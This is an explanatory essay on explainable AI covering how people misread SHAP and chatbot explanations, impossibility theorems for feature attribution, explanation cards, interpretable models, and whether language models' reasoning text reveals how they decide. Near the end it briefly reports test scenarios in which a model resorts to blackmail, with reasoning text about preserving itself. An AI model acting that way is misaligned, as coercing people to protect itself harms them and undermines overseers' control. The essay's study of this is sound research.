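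A person who answered "cannot tell" to every question would score 60%, better than most people managed without a chatbot, so caution alone could raise the overall scores. The Navigator also raised accuracy on the questions that SHAP scores could answer, from 67.6% with the explanation alone to 80.4%, so people were not simply refusing to draw conclusions. Two of the overall averages don't match their parts. Weighting the SHAP results by the number of questions gives about 44% for the explanation alone and 72% for the Navigator, which is a few points below the reported figures but still leaves the Navigator well ahead.

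Part of the Navigator's lead over the explanation alone may come from the instructions. People with a chatbot were told to find out what the explanation could and could not provide, and they saw suggested questions about its limits. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since both groups had these instructions and took about the same time. The full Navigator did better on out-of-scope questions by 16 points for SHAP scores and 26 for ICE curves. Seeing where an answer can be found apparently also helps people remember which questions the explanation doesn't answer.

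The experiment did not include a chatbot that offered the right chart without explaining the limit of the first one. The only evidence that this approach doesn't work comes from the nine interviews. Step 4 may provide most of the benefit, and step 3 may add little once people have a suitable alternative.

The study also used one small credit model, didn't test counterfactuals in the experiment, and questioned people soon after they had practised. Nobody knows whether they would remember the limits a month later, when a real refusal letter arrived. Even straight after using the Navigator, people missed more than a third of the out-of-scope questions.

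Participants' accuracy differed a great deal between the three conditions, but their ratings of how easy the explanations were to understand did not differ significantly. Those ratings alone would have revealed little of the difference in accuracy.

### Trained readers make mistakes too

Most of these participants knew little about AI. Data scientists use tools like SHAP, so they might know what the charts leave out. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Interpreting Interpretability* by planting six faults in a dataset and a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For one fault, they replaced the ages of a tenth of the high earners with 38, the average age, to imitate a common way of filling in missing data. This made the model's predictions jump for people aged 38.

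Eleven data scientists explored the model using either SHAP or a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature so that people can inspect it directly. Only four became suspicious of the jump at age 38. One of the others wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". The chart correctly showed that the model favoured 38-year-olds, but it didn't support the inference that being 38 had something to do with earning more. On average the participants found 2.5 of the six faults, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

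Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis measured on a chart explaining one prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. Many thought it showed the model's prediction. Describing the axis is harder than finding the largest bar, so this result doesn't mean that data scientists read charts worse than the public.

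About half of the people surveyed saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared to be the most important. This lowered their confidence in the model but not in the explanations, and they were just as willing to deploy the model. People with more machine learning experience read the charts somewhat more accurately and were somewhat warier of deploying the model.

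Some participants had trusted SHAP because it was popular and publicly available. SHAP has become more familiar since then, but people still find it hard to interpret. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP to study a model of who survived the Titanic. The novices answered 80.9% of the questions correctly and the experts 74.2%, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. All were between 21 and 30, so even the experts were fairly early in their careers.

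Novices tended to treat SHAP's output as the truth about the data. Experts skimmed the charts, checked things with their own code, and sometimes blamed SHAP for faults in the data or model. One expert wondered whether a SHAP value of −0.86 was a slope, the rate at which the prediction changes as the feature changes. It isn't a slope, since Anna and Boris both have a SHAP value of −3 but the slope of the score is +4 for Anna and −4 for Boris. The expert had at least noticed that something was missing, while the lay participants who made this mistake about Alex's scores assumed an answer and carried on.

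### Faith in unlabelled numbers

Readers can also trust an explanation that gives them almost nothing to go on. In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without a background in AI. Participants watched three robots cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to bring food to stranded space explorers. The robots made identical moves, but one described each move and gave a reason, one only described it, and the third displayed numbers.

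The numbers were Q-values, the robot's learned estimates of how good each possible action was. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021), an earlier discussion of the experiment, notes that participants did not know this, nor which number belonged to which action. They could therefore conclude very little from the display. Both groups still had unwarranted faith in the numbers, and Ehsan and colleagues found that the group with an AI background was more prone to it. Some people took their own inability to understand the numbers as a sign that the robot was intelligent.

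The researchers showed the numbers in good faith, but *Explainability Pitfalls* points out that a dishonest designer could exploit the same reaction by displaying invented ones. The study measured what people thought of the robots, so it doesn't establish that misplaced trust would lead them to worse decisions. It does show that people with technical training can find a display more persuasive without learning more from it.

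### Would a conversation help?

*Explanations as Dialogues* uses imagined scenarios, not an experiment, to argue for explanation as a two-way conversation. In one, a student called Kimi gets the same kind of algebra problem wrong three times, and an AI tutor gives her the same correct explanation each time. Her real mistake is about which term to isolate first. The paper suggests that a human tutor would notice the pattern and try something else.

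The ordinary chatbot that failed in the interviews answered each question correctly without accounting for what the person already believed, much as Kimi's tutor did. Its failure is evidence against using conversation merely to deliver more charts, not against this proposal. The Navigator is closer to the human tutor because it treats a question as a possible sign that the person has misread the chart in front of them.

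Chatbots have done better in some other studies. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which people understood a model better after using a conversational system than a static display. Such studies usually test whether people understand how the model behaves, so they can miss false beliefs about what an explanation supports.

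In their own pilot study, 42 people predicted hourly bicycle rentals with the help of a model and charts of how each feature affected its predictions. One group could question a chatbot about the charts, while the other could read a fixed set of questions and answers. After this help was removed, participants correctly answered about 48% of questions about the model's behaviour, compared with 20% for guessing, and there was no difference between the groups. A study this small could easily miss a modest benefit. Because every participant had some form of help, the study also can't show whether either kind was better than none.

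In another scenario from *Explanations as Dialogues*, a travel assistant tells David that it recommended family-friendly parks because he had mentioned travelling with a child. The answer fits everything he has said, but he cannot tell whether his remark affected the recommendation or the assistant only used it to justify the recommendation afterwards. The better a reply fits the conversation, the less likely he is to question it. The Navigator reduces the risk of such after-the-fact justifications by calculating its charts from the model, though its replies still depend on a language model choosing the right chart.

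A harder problem is that someone who has misread a chart may see no reason to ask about it. If Boris believes his −3 means he needs more loans, he thinks he already has his answer. The Navigator relies on people asking questions, and participants in its test had to ask at least ten. In the bicycle study, where the help was optional, Kruschel and colleagues report only modest use. A card listing an explanation's limits would at least reach people who ask nothing, but they would have to recognise their own mistake in the list.

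## What feature scores can and cannot say about a model

Anna and Boris received the same SHAP score but needed opposite remedies. Better charts or better-trained readers would not have helped, because the score did not contain the information they needed. Researchers have since proved several theorems about what feature scores leave out, which are easier to follow once you know how SHAP is calculated.

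### The Shapley formula

The game-theory rule behind SHAP comes from Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953. With the input features as the players, the score of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

- d is the number of features, and J is a set of features that leaves out j. The sum runs over every such set, including the empty one.
- v(J) is the model's average output when the features in J keep the applicant's values and the others take values from a reference group.
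- v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) is how far that average moves when j takes the applicant's value too.
- The factorials give each set a weight. If someone revealed the applicant's features one at a time in random order, the weight is the chance that exactly the features in J would come before j.

A feature's SHAP score is therefore the average change in the model's output when that feature's value is revealed, taken over all possible orders of revealing the features. Ruth's scores add up to −16 because the output is the reference average of 58 points when nothing is revealed and her own 42 when everything is.

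Ruth's four features form 16 sets, but 30 features form more than a billion. A fast algorithm avoids going through all of them for decision trees. For other models, the usual software estimates the Shapley values from a sample of sets and a sample of the reference group. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured the effect of this sampling on one small neural network with 30 input features. They recalculated its SHAP scores 20 times, each time with a different sample of 50 reference cases. The order of importance was unstable for 47 of the 435 pairs of features. With 200 reference cases, it was unstable for 18 pairs. More computing power reduces this sampling error, but the problems below remain even when the Shapley values are exact.

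### Models that agree about every applicant

Suppose a lender records each applicant's income twice, once from the employer (a) and once from the tax office (b), and the two figures always match. The lender measures both in units of $10,000 above or below the average. Clara earns $20,000 less than average, so both of her figures are −2.

The lender could use 10a, 10b or 5a + 5b to calculate how many points to add to an average score. All three models give the same result for every real applicant, and Clara gets −20. With two features, the Shapley formula for a becomes

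φₐ = ½ [v({a}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({a, b}) − v({b})]

For the model 10a, v(∅) and v({b}) are 0, while v({a}) and v({a, b}) are −20, so a scores −20 and b scores 0. For 5a + 5b, fixing either feature alone gives −10, so each scores −10. The model 20a − 10b makes the same predictions as both.

| Model | Clara's result | SHAP score for a | SHAP score for b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a | −20 | −20 | 0 |
| 10b | −20 | 0 | −20 |
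| 5a + 5b | −20 | −10 | −10 |
| 20a − 10b | −20 | −40 | +20 |

Each row describes its model correctly. But any two numbers that add up to −20 could appear in the table, and no record of real applicants would show which row's model the lender is using. SHAP gives the models different scores only because it runs them on applicants who could not exist. To compute v({a}), it combines Clara's employer figure with other people's tax figures.

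A variant called conditional SHAP fills in only values that can occur together. If a is −2, then b must be −2 as well, so all four models now receive the same scores, (−10, −10). But this gives b half of the total even in a model that never uses it.

Clara can conclude that her income lowered her score by 20 points, since that is true in every row. Whether the employer's income figure or the tax office's mattered more depends on which model the lender happened to build.

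### The Attribution Impossibility

Few real features match exactly, but many overlap, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. Caraker and colleagues proved in May 2026 that no ranking of strongly overlapping features can have three desirable properties at once. They measure the importance of feature j in a model f with a number, φⱼ(f), such as the average size of its SHAP scores over many people. They then define the properties as follows:

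- A ranking is faithful to f if it places j above k whenever φⱼ(f) is greater than φₖ(f).
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that the training procedure could produce.
- It is complete if it places one feature above the other in every pair, with no ties.

The proof's one assumption is that, for any two features in an overlapping group, some model relies more on the first and another relies more on the second. This is called the Rashomon property, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of a crime.

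The lender's models 10a and 10b show how the proof works. A complete ranking must put either a or b on top, and a stable one must make the same choice for both models. If it puts a on top, it isn't faithful to 10b, where b matters more, and if it puts b on top, it isn't faithful to 10a.

Caraker and colleagues sum this up as "pick two", but under their definitions faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. Faithfulness to 10a requires a to come first, so a tie between a and b isn't faithful either. The slogan is correct if a faithful ranking only has to avoid reversing the model's order, which is the weaker meaning they use in their later calculations.

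The proof is only four lines long, so the theorem's practical importance depends on how often its assumption holds. The paper shows it holds when two features play the same role in the data and a partly random training procedure treats them alike. Each feature then ranks higher in half of all training runs, so two runs disagree on the order with probability 2 × ½ × ½ = ½.

The paper also estimates how unevenly a single model will divide importance between two equally useful features with correlation ρ. For gradient boosting, which builds a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, an idealised calculation puts the ratio of their importances at 1/(1 − ρ²), or about 5.3 when ρ is 0.9. In tests with XGBoost, a gradient boosting program, the ratio was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees three levels deep, so the formula is a rough guide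 at best. The ratio approaches 1 in large random forests, whose trees don't depend on one another. For Lasso, a method that drops features from a linear model, the paper gives an infinite ratio at any correlation, but this is too strong because Lasso often keeps both features when they are weakly correlated.

### How often retraining changes the ranking

Caraker and colleagues tested this on real data by training 50 XGBoost models on a standard dataset of 569 breast tumours with 30 measurements each. Two of the measurements, the largest perimeter and the largest area, have a correlation of 0.98, and pairs of models disagreed 48% of the time about which mattered more. For another two measurements, with a correlation of 0.82, pairs disagreed only 2% of the time because one was clearly more important. A ranking is unstable when features are correlated and matter about equally.

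It is unclear how nearly equal they must be. With the same correlation of 0.9 and the same gap between two features' true effects, disagreement occurred 48% of the time in one of the paper's simulations and never in another.

Of the 435 pairs of tumour measurements, 162 changed order in more than a tenth of comparisons. Part of this instability came from the experiment itself, since each model had different training and test cases, but 102 pairs were still unstable when the researchers held those cases fixed. Small neural networks were less stable, with 380 unstable pairs. In a survey of 77 public datasets, the paper reports instability in 68%.

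Other researchers have found similar instability in medical networks. *Signal or noise?* compared networks that classify heart traces and differed only in the random seed used in training. All were accurate, but the correlation between their attributions averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 even for recognising a normal heart rhythm, where few parts of the trace should matter.

If income and debt ratio are correlated and matter about equally, this means Ruth can't get a general answer to "does the lender care more about my income or my debt ratio?" US lenders must give applicants the principal reasons for a refusal, and Caraker and colleagues point out that the stated reason could depend on the random seed. In their test, 28% of reasons changed between models when the correlation was 0.9. None changed at correlations of 0.5 to 0.7, but 20% did at 0.3, so a low correlation doesn't guarantee a stable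 reason.

The theorem doesn't rule out ranking the features of a single model. Caraker and colleagues warn that a SHAP audit for discrimination can be a coin flip, for example when an auditor checks whether a model relies on postcode, which may stand in for race, or on income. Their warning applies to auditors who examine separately trained models. Two auditors who examine the same deployed network should get the same ranking, apart from sampling error.

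### Averaging over many models

Caraker and colleagues propose a method called DASH, which trains many models with different seeds and averages their importance scores. It reports features as tied when the average can't reliably separate them. A refusal letter might then give income and debt ratio as joint reasons. The lender keeps using its original model and changes only the explanation.

In one simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models cut disagreements within overlapping groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. For tumour perimeter and area, however, two averages of 25 models still disagreed 29.8% of the time. The number of models needed to bring this down to 5% is roughly

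M = 2.71 × σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the average gap in importance between the two features and σ is how much that gap varies from model to model. For perimeter and area, the formula gives about 120. The paper also reports no disagreement with 50 models, but it had only 50 models to draw on, so there was probably nothing to compare that average with.

A greater difficulty is that DASH explains what models of this kind tend to rely on, but one particular model refused Ruth. If that model is 10a, a tie between a and b misdescribes it. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that anyone debugging a deployed system use that model's own scores, with a warning about their instability. For a letter to an applicant, a combined score for the overlapping features seems better than either DASH's scores or the single model's. For example, Clara's combined income score was −20 in every version of the model.

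### When attribution methods disagree

Attribution methods can also give conflicting results for the same model. Suppose a lender deducts the same 20 points whether an applicant has a recent late payment, an overdrawn account, or both. Omar has both, and the reference group has neither.

Removing one feature at a time gives each a score of 0, because the other still triggers the deduction. SHAP gives each −10, because whichever feature is revealed first causes the whole drop, and each comes first half the time. In a counterfactual explanation, Omar has to fix both to avoid the deduction. All three results are correct, but the scores can mislead him depending on what he wants to know. From the 0, he could rightly conclude that clearing his overdraft alone wouldn't help, but wrongly conclude that the overdraft had nothing to do with his lower score. The −10 correctly reflects the overdraft's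 role, but he might take it to mean that clearing the overdraft alone would help.

Attribution methods can give widely different results, which Krishna and colleagues named the disagreement problem in a 2022 paper on how practitioners deal with it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies that found such disagreement, or found that one method's results changed with its settings. It also cites work showing that a company could develop a model so that its explanations always look harmless. A company that may choose the method after seeing the scores wouldn't need to develop the model that way, because it could pick a method whose scores look harmless. Explanations would be harder to manipulate if the company had to state the question first and then use a method that answers it.

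### Guessing the model's behaviour from its scores

Even with one model and one agreed method, the scores may not reveal how the model behaves. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), by Blair Bilodeau and colleagues, proves this for all methods with two properties. They call a method complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output, which has nothing to do with ties in a ranking. A method is linear if adding two models together also adds their scores. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. (Caraker and colleagues describe the result as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, which SHAP itself contradicts.)

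The theorem concerns readers who use scores to decide between two possibilities, such as whether increasing a feature would raise or lower the output. One measure of their success adds the share of "raise" cases they get right to the share of "lower" cases they get right. Someone who tosses a coin gets ½ + ½ = 1, and someone who always answers "raise" gets 1 + 0 = 1. For a moderately flexible class of models, which includes neural networks, no rule based on the scores alone can guarantee more than 1.

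Anna and Boris, for example, both have a score of −3, so any rule based only on that score must give them the same advice, which will be right for one and wrong for the other. The general proof relies on the fact that a flexible model can change direction sharply near one applicant and make up for it elsewhere, leaving the scores unchanged.

An applicant therefore can't reliably work out from SHAP scores alone whether lowering her card use would help, or whether the model responds to that feature at all for people like her. Both conclusions depend on the model being flexible and the changes in question being small compared with the spread of the reference group. An applicant who knows that the lender uses a linear model can learn much more. Clara could divide her score of −20 by her distance from the average, −2, and find that each extra $10,000 is worth 10 points.

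The theorem also describes the worst case, so in practice SHAP may often do better than random guessing, but the scores don't show when it does. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest running the model again on the changed input, which they found can outperform more elaborate attribution methods once the question is precise. An ICE curve shows the results of doing this for Ruth's card use, but only someone with access to the model can draw one.

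Running the model again won't show whether a feature is related to loan repayment. Suppose an income figure includes a one-off bonus that is unrelated to repayment, and a second feature records the bonus alone. A good model would subtract the bonus to recover regular pay. An applicant with a large bonus would then receive a negative SHAP score for it, even though people with large bonuses repay as often as everyone else. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reviews proofs that SHAP, LIME, Integrated Gradients and counterfactuals all give importance to suppressors. These scores are faithful to the model, but they aren't evidence that bonuses are linked to default.

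### When an explanation rules anything out

Günther and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether a reader learns anything from an explanation beyond the prediction. They start with all the models the reader considers possible. Learning that Ruth scored 42 rules out every model that would have given her another score, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it also narrows down the scores the model could give other applicants. It is uninformative if, for practically any finite list of other applicants, every set of scores that was possible before the explanation is still possible after it.

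By this standard, whether a method works depends mostly on how complicated the model is allowed to be. The table gives their main results. (An anchor is a rule, such as "income under $30,000 and two or more loans", together with the share of people covered by the rule who get the same decision. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes slightly.)

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if |
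|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any smooth function | The gradient is limited in size and can't change too fast |
| SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth has a known limit |
| Anchor | A decision tree of any depth, when the rule has exceptions | The depth has a known limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual, not necessarily the nearest | A decision tree of any depth, or any continuous function | The tree's depth has a known limit |
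| Counterfactual, guaranteed to be the nearest | (No such case among these models) | The model is any of these trees or functions |

The proof for SHAP relies on the fact that Ruth's scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one exact value with hers. If the features are continuous, like income measured to a tiny fraction of a cent, other applicants almost never share an exact value with her. A deep enough tree can put each of them in a separate branch and give them any output, while Ruth's explanation stays the same. Collecting explanations for more applicants doesn't help, because the result holds for any finite number of them.

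Gradients can fail even for models that are almost linear. If the lender's model follows a straight line except for wobbles of up to a thousandth of a point, those wobbles can turn the gradient at Ruth's position in any direction.

Under these conditions, Ruth can't be certain from an explanation how the model would treat someone slightly different from her, including herself next year. A counterfactual that is guaranteed to be the nearest shows that no smaller change would have been enough, but not that a larger one would work. Most software can't guarantee the nearest counterfactual because it stops searching once it finds a reasonably close one.

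These results are less bleak than they sound because they rest on two assumptions. The first is that the features are continuous, but many facts on a loan form are whole numbers or categories shared by thousands of applicants. The SHAP proof doesn't cover those, and Günther and colleagues show that SHAP is informative for models that treat everyone within a band of values alike, if every combination of bands occurs in the data. The second assumption is that the reader wants certainty. Someone who reasonably believes that lenders rarely use wildly jagged models could still learn a lot from an explanation. Günther and colleagues leave this kind of probable inference for future work.

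Being informative is also a low standard. An explanation only has to rule out one pattern of scores to meet it, and that may not help Ruth at all. But if an explanation rules out no patterns, rewording it can't add the missing information.

### Explanation cards

The lender could supply it by checking how the model behaves for similar applicants and telling the applicant the result. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) propose reporting this on a card that accompanies each explanation and describes in plain language which conclusions hold and which don't.

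Their first example uses a decision tree trained on old German credit records. An applicant with no savings is refused, and the counterfactual explanation is that they would be approved if they saved 100 Deutschmarks. People usually assume that saving more would also work, and that small changes in their lives meanwhile won't matter. According to the card, any amount above 100 marks is enough as long as the applicant doesn't open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a new job or another dependant might. The card also shows that similar applicants under 26.5 years old were refused for the same reason.

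This is much more useful than the counterfactual alone. It also shows that opening a checking account could apparently make someone lose the loan, an odd rule that a regulator might want to ask about.

SHAP needs a more complicated card. The second example is for a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. The doctor's 43-year-old patient has a SHAP score of −0.22 for age. A common chart plots many patients' SHAP scores for age against their ages. If the scores rise with age, the doctor may conclude that the model would give this patient a higher risk at 53. In one case, Günther and colleagues found that the scores in the chart rose with age, but the predicted risk fell as they increased the patient's age in the model. This happened because changing the age can also change the SHAP scores of other features, such as chest pain during exercise.

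The card therefore uses the patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. It changes the age of each, reruns the model, and draws two lines to mark the largest and smallest effects. The doctor should use the chart to judge the effect of age for patients like this one only if the lines are close together.

SHAP charts match a model's behaviour exactly when the model is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate curve for each feature. Günther and colleagues prove an approximate version for small regions. Suppose that, for each of d features, the SHAP score has an average variance of at most ε among patients with the same value of that feature. An additive model can then match the real one in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε. With ten features, the limit is 100 times ε, so the guarantee is useful only if the scores vary very little among such patients.

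The cards address the mathematical objection well, because a counterfactual or SHAP score that comes with a large enough stable region is provably informative. Sometimes the card will show only that the region is tiny, which is also useful to know. But the guarantee applies to only one version of the model. If the lender retrains it before the applicant has saved 100 marks, the card may no longer be true. This matters most for people trying to change a decision.

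Nobody has shown that people understand the cards. Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work and concede that the SHAP card is technical. The closest evidence is from the Explanation Navigator, where hearing about an explanation's limits helped people, but they still made many mistakes. Günther and colleagues also argue that cards could help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be clear enough that the organisations using them can interpret the output. This requirement takes effect in December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring, so there is time to test the cards on loan applicants and doctors.

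### Models that people can read

The loan card explains a decision tree. A small tree hardly needs a separate explanation, because the lender could show the applicant the few questions that led to the refusal. In a 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin argued more generally that researchers should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. Günther and colleagues quote her as calling explanations produced after the fact "misleading and often wrong". Rudin also argued that when the data consist of meaningful features, as in lending, simple models are often about as accurate as complicated ones.

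The theorems support much of her argument. SHAP is most reliable on additive models, where people need it least because they can read each score directly from the feature's curve. Günther and colleagues suspect that useful explanations for every applicant are possible only if the model is already simple. Someone who can see the whole model doesn't have to guess what it would do with a different application.

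Readability doesn't solve the problem of overlapping features, though. The models 10a, 10b and 5a + 5b are all extremely simple, yet the reasons for the same decision differ between them. A readable model does let the lender see the choice of features and defend it, for example on the grounds that the tax office's figure is harder to fake. But it doesn't help someone who has to explain an existing chatbot or image classifier, which may have no simple replacement.

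*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested whether people use what they can read about a model. In a series of experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone got the same predictions, but only some participants saw the model's internal weights, and the model displayed either two features or eight.

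People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were better at working out what it would predict, but they didn't follow its advice more closely. People who saw a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers' best explanation was information overload, with participants paying attention to the weights and missing that an apartment was unusual.

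These results suggest that a readable model doesn't automatically make its users better at catching errors. They don't show that users would catch more errors with a black box and SHAP scores, because the experiments didn't compare the two. The participants were also members of the public making quick estimates, while Rudin's argument matters at least as much for auditors and developers, who can study a model for days. Even so, the data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study, some of whom had a readable additive model, missed many of the planted faults. A lender that switches to a readable model would be wise to flag unusual applications separately, since its loan officers may not notice them by reading the weights.

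## Whether a model's written reasoning shows how it reached its answer

Nobody can read the billions of weights in a large language model the way a loan officer can read a small decision tree. But many language models now write out reasoning in ordinary sentences before they give an answer. Suppose the lender replaces its network with one of these models. Before refusing Ruth, the model writes that her income is steady and she pays on time, but that using 80% of her card limit is risky for someone with such a short credit history.

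This reasoning text looks like the ideal human-centred explanation. It is in plain language, it picks out a couple of causes, as people do when they explain things, and Ruth could ask follow-up questions about it. It also comes before the decision, whereas SHAP scores are calculated separately afterwards, so she seems to be watching the model decide.

### Three claims about reasoning text

If Ruth takes the text as the explanation of her refusal, she relies on three claims:

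- The text is readable, so she can follow it.
- The model used the text, so a different text could have led to a different answer.
- She can tell from reading the text how the model used it, for example whether the sentence about her card led to the refusal.

The third claim doesn't follow from the other two. *State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an analogy. In it, you solve a problem on a whiteboard, but your memory resets every ten seconds. After each reset, you can read the board and add one word. You would have to write down intermediate results, but you would do some of the work in your head, and you might use abbreviations only you understand. A visitor could read the whole board and still be wrong about how you solved the problem. A language model is in a similar position because it writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and carries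 nothing forward that it couldn't work out again from the text.

They also describe a program that produces the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 by calculating each number from all the earlier ones. The program needs the earlier numbers, but those numbers don't show the rule it applies to them. Another program could add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one back. Its output would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which is just as useful to the program but misleading to anyone else.

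These examples show that text can help a model without explaining what the model did. They don't show that real models write this way. Levy and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that reasoning text is not a faithful explanation. Those experiments found that the text sometimes leaves out important influences and that models sometimes ignore parts of it. This makes it unreliable as an explanation, but it could still be right much of the time.

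### Finding the sentence that mattered

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested the third claim on people. They treated each sentence as a step, and counted one step as a cause of a later one if deleting it changed the later one's meaning:

sᵢ → sⱼ if and only if M(q, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁) ≉ M(q, s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁ without sᵢ)

- q is the question and s₁, s₂ and so on are the sentences of the reasoning text.
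- M(…) is the next sentence the model writes after reading what is in the brackets.
- ≉ means "differs in meaning from".

The test leaves out the sentence just before sⱼ, because a model that loses its last sentence will simply write it again.

Two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each solved 15 school arithmetic problems correctly. The researchers deleted sentences one at a time from the model's written reasoning and had the model rewrite a later sentence. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the rewritten sentence could not differ by chance. A separate language model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers kept only the clear cases, and agreed with all 200 ratings they checked by hand.

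The researchers made 50 questions from these results. Each question marked four sentences that came before a target sentence, exactly one of which was a cause of it. The 80 participants, who all had degrees and spoke English as their first language, had to pick out the cause. As a hint, they saw how the target sentence would begin without the cause.

Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The best participant scored 48%. People spent 52 seconds on a typical question, but taking longer didn't help, and neither did a scientific background or experience with AI. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time.

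One question used a problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." These were the candidates:

- **A:** an opening remark that James is doing sprints
- **B:** a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- **C:** "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- **D:** a suggestion to begin by understanding the components

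The right answer is C, even though B contains the fact in the target sentence. Without C, the model began its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. A likely reason is that the model could still read the 60 metres in the original problem after B was deleted, while C had started it going through the facts one at a time.

Scores also differed widely between the models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9% on Qwen's, which is worse than guessing. Like the ICE curves in the Navigator experiment, Qwen's texts seem to have led people to particular wrong answers.

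### What deleting a sentence measures

Choosing B doesn't prove that a participant misunderstood where the fact came from. The model may well have taken the 60 metres from B, and the deletion test can't rule this out, because when two things can each produce a result, removing only one changes nothing. Removing Omar's late payment while his account is still overdrawn has the same problem. B was still the wrong answer, because the instructions asked what would happen if a sentence disappeared.

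Small deletions can also have unexpected effects. In another problem, DeepSeek-R1 worked out that 16 glasses would cost $64 and then wrote "Wait, is that right?" Most participants attributed this question to the sentence that calculated the discount, but the cause was the opening "Okay, let's see." When those words were deleted, the model went on to state the total. They don't seem like a reason for doubt. When two continuations are almost equally likely, an irrelevant change may switch the model from one to the other.

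Instead of editing the reasoning text, researchers can resample it by generating many continuations from the same point and comparing where they lead. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) found that artificial edits had small and unstable effects on models' decisions compared with resampling. It also found that important planning sentences are hard to remove, because the model tends to write them again, but that removing them has large effects. This makes a planning sentence more believable as a cause of the answer than a phrase like "Okay, let's see."

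The test also measures influence on a later sentence rather than on the answer. In the example about James, the answer is 540 metres a week whichever fact the model mentions first. Ruth would care much more about why the model refused her than about why one sentence followed another.

School arithmetic may also be a poor test, since a strong model can probably solve some of these problems without writing anything down. But studies of other tasks and methods have found similar results. In *ReasoningFlow*, Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) developed a scheme for labelling how steps connect, such as which step follows from which. Four of the researchers applied it to 31 texts and agreed closely, scoring 0.92 on a measure where 1 is perfect. A language model then labelled many more texts.

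Lee and colleagues compared these labels with measured influence in one model's answers to competition mathematics problems. They hid each step from the model and recorded how much the probabilities of later words changed. The measurements predicted the labelled connections no better than assuming that each step depends on the ones nearest to it. People can therefore agree on how the steps in a text are connected even when those connections don't match what influenced the model.

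*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that the steps that mattered could be identified from the text alone reasonably well in wrong answers, but hardly at all in right ones. Macar and colleagues give an example from test scenarios where a model may resort to blackmail. The model's reasoning text can contain sentences about preserving itself that sound like the motive, but resampling showed that they had little effect on whether the model chose blackmail.

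Together, these studies make it doubtful that people can tell how a model used its reasoning text just by reading it. But the 29% figure comes from one demanding test of two models from 2025, so it is not a general measure of readers' accuracy.

### Does useful text have to be hard to read?

Developers want reasoning text to improve a model's answers, and readers want to understand it. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, tested whether these aims conflict. They trained four small language models on questions about which events happened at the same time, pairing each correct answer with one of four kinds of text. A separate group of 25 people rated each kind.

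| Text | "I could follow each step" (out of 5) | Mental demand (higher is harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning text | 3.46 | 4.65 |
| A language model's summary of it | 4.54 | 2.87 |
| A language model's explanation based on it | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct steps from a simple program | 4.84 | 2.31 |

Training on the full reasoning text gave the most accurate answers for three of the four models. The program's steps, which people found easiest to follow, helped the models least. Summaries and explanations generally fell in between on both accuracy and ease of following.

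Length may largely explain why the most useful text was also the hardest to read. The program only extracted the relevant facts from a passage, while DeepSeek-R1 wrote at length, which gives a model more to learn from but makes the text harder for a person to follow. The study also measured how well the text taught other models, and what helps them may differ from what helped DeepSeek-R1 itself.

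Participants gave the full text the lowest marks for "faithfulness" too, but this rating doesn't show whether the text matched what DeepSeek-R1 did. Participants judged whether the reasoning had major gaps and whether it agreed with the facts supplied, and a made-up explanation could do well on both.

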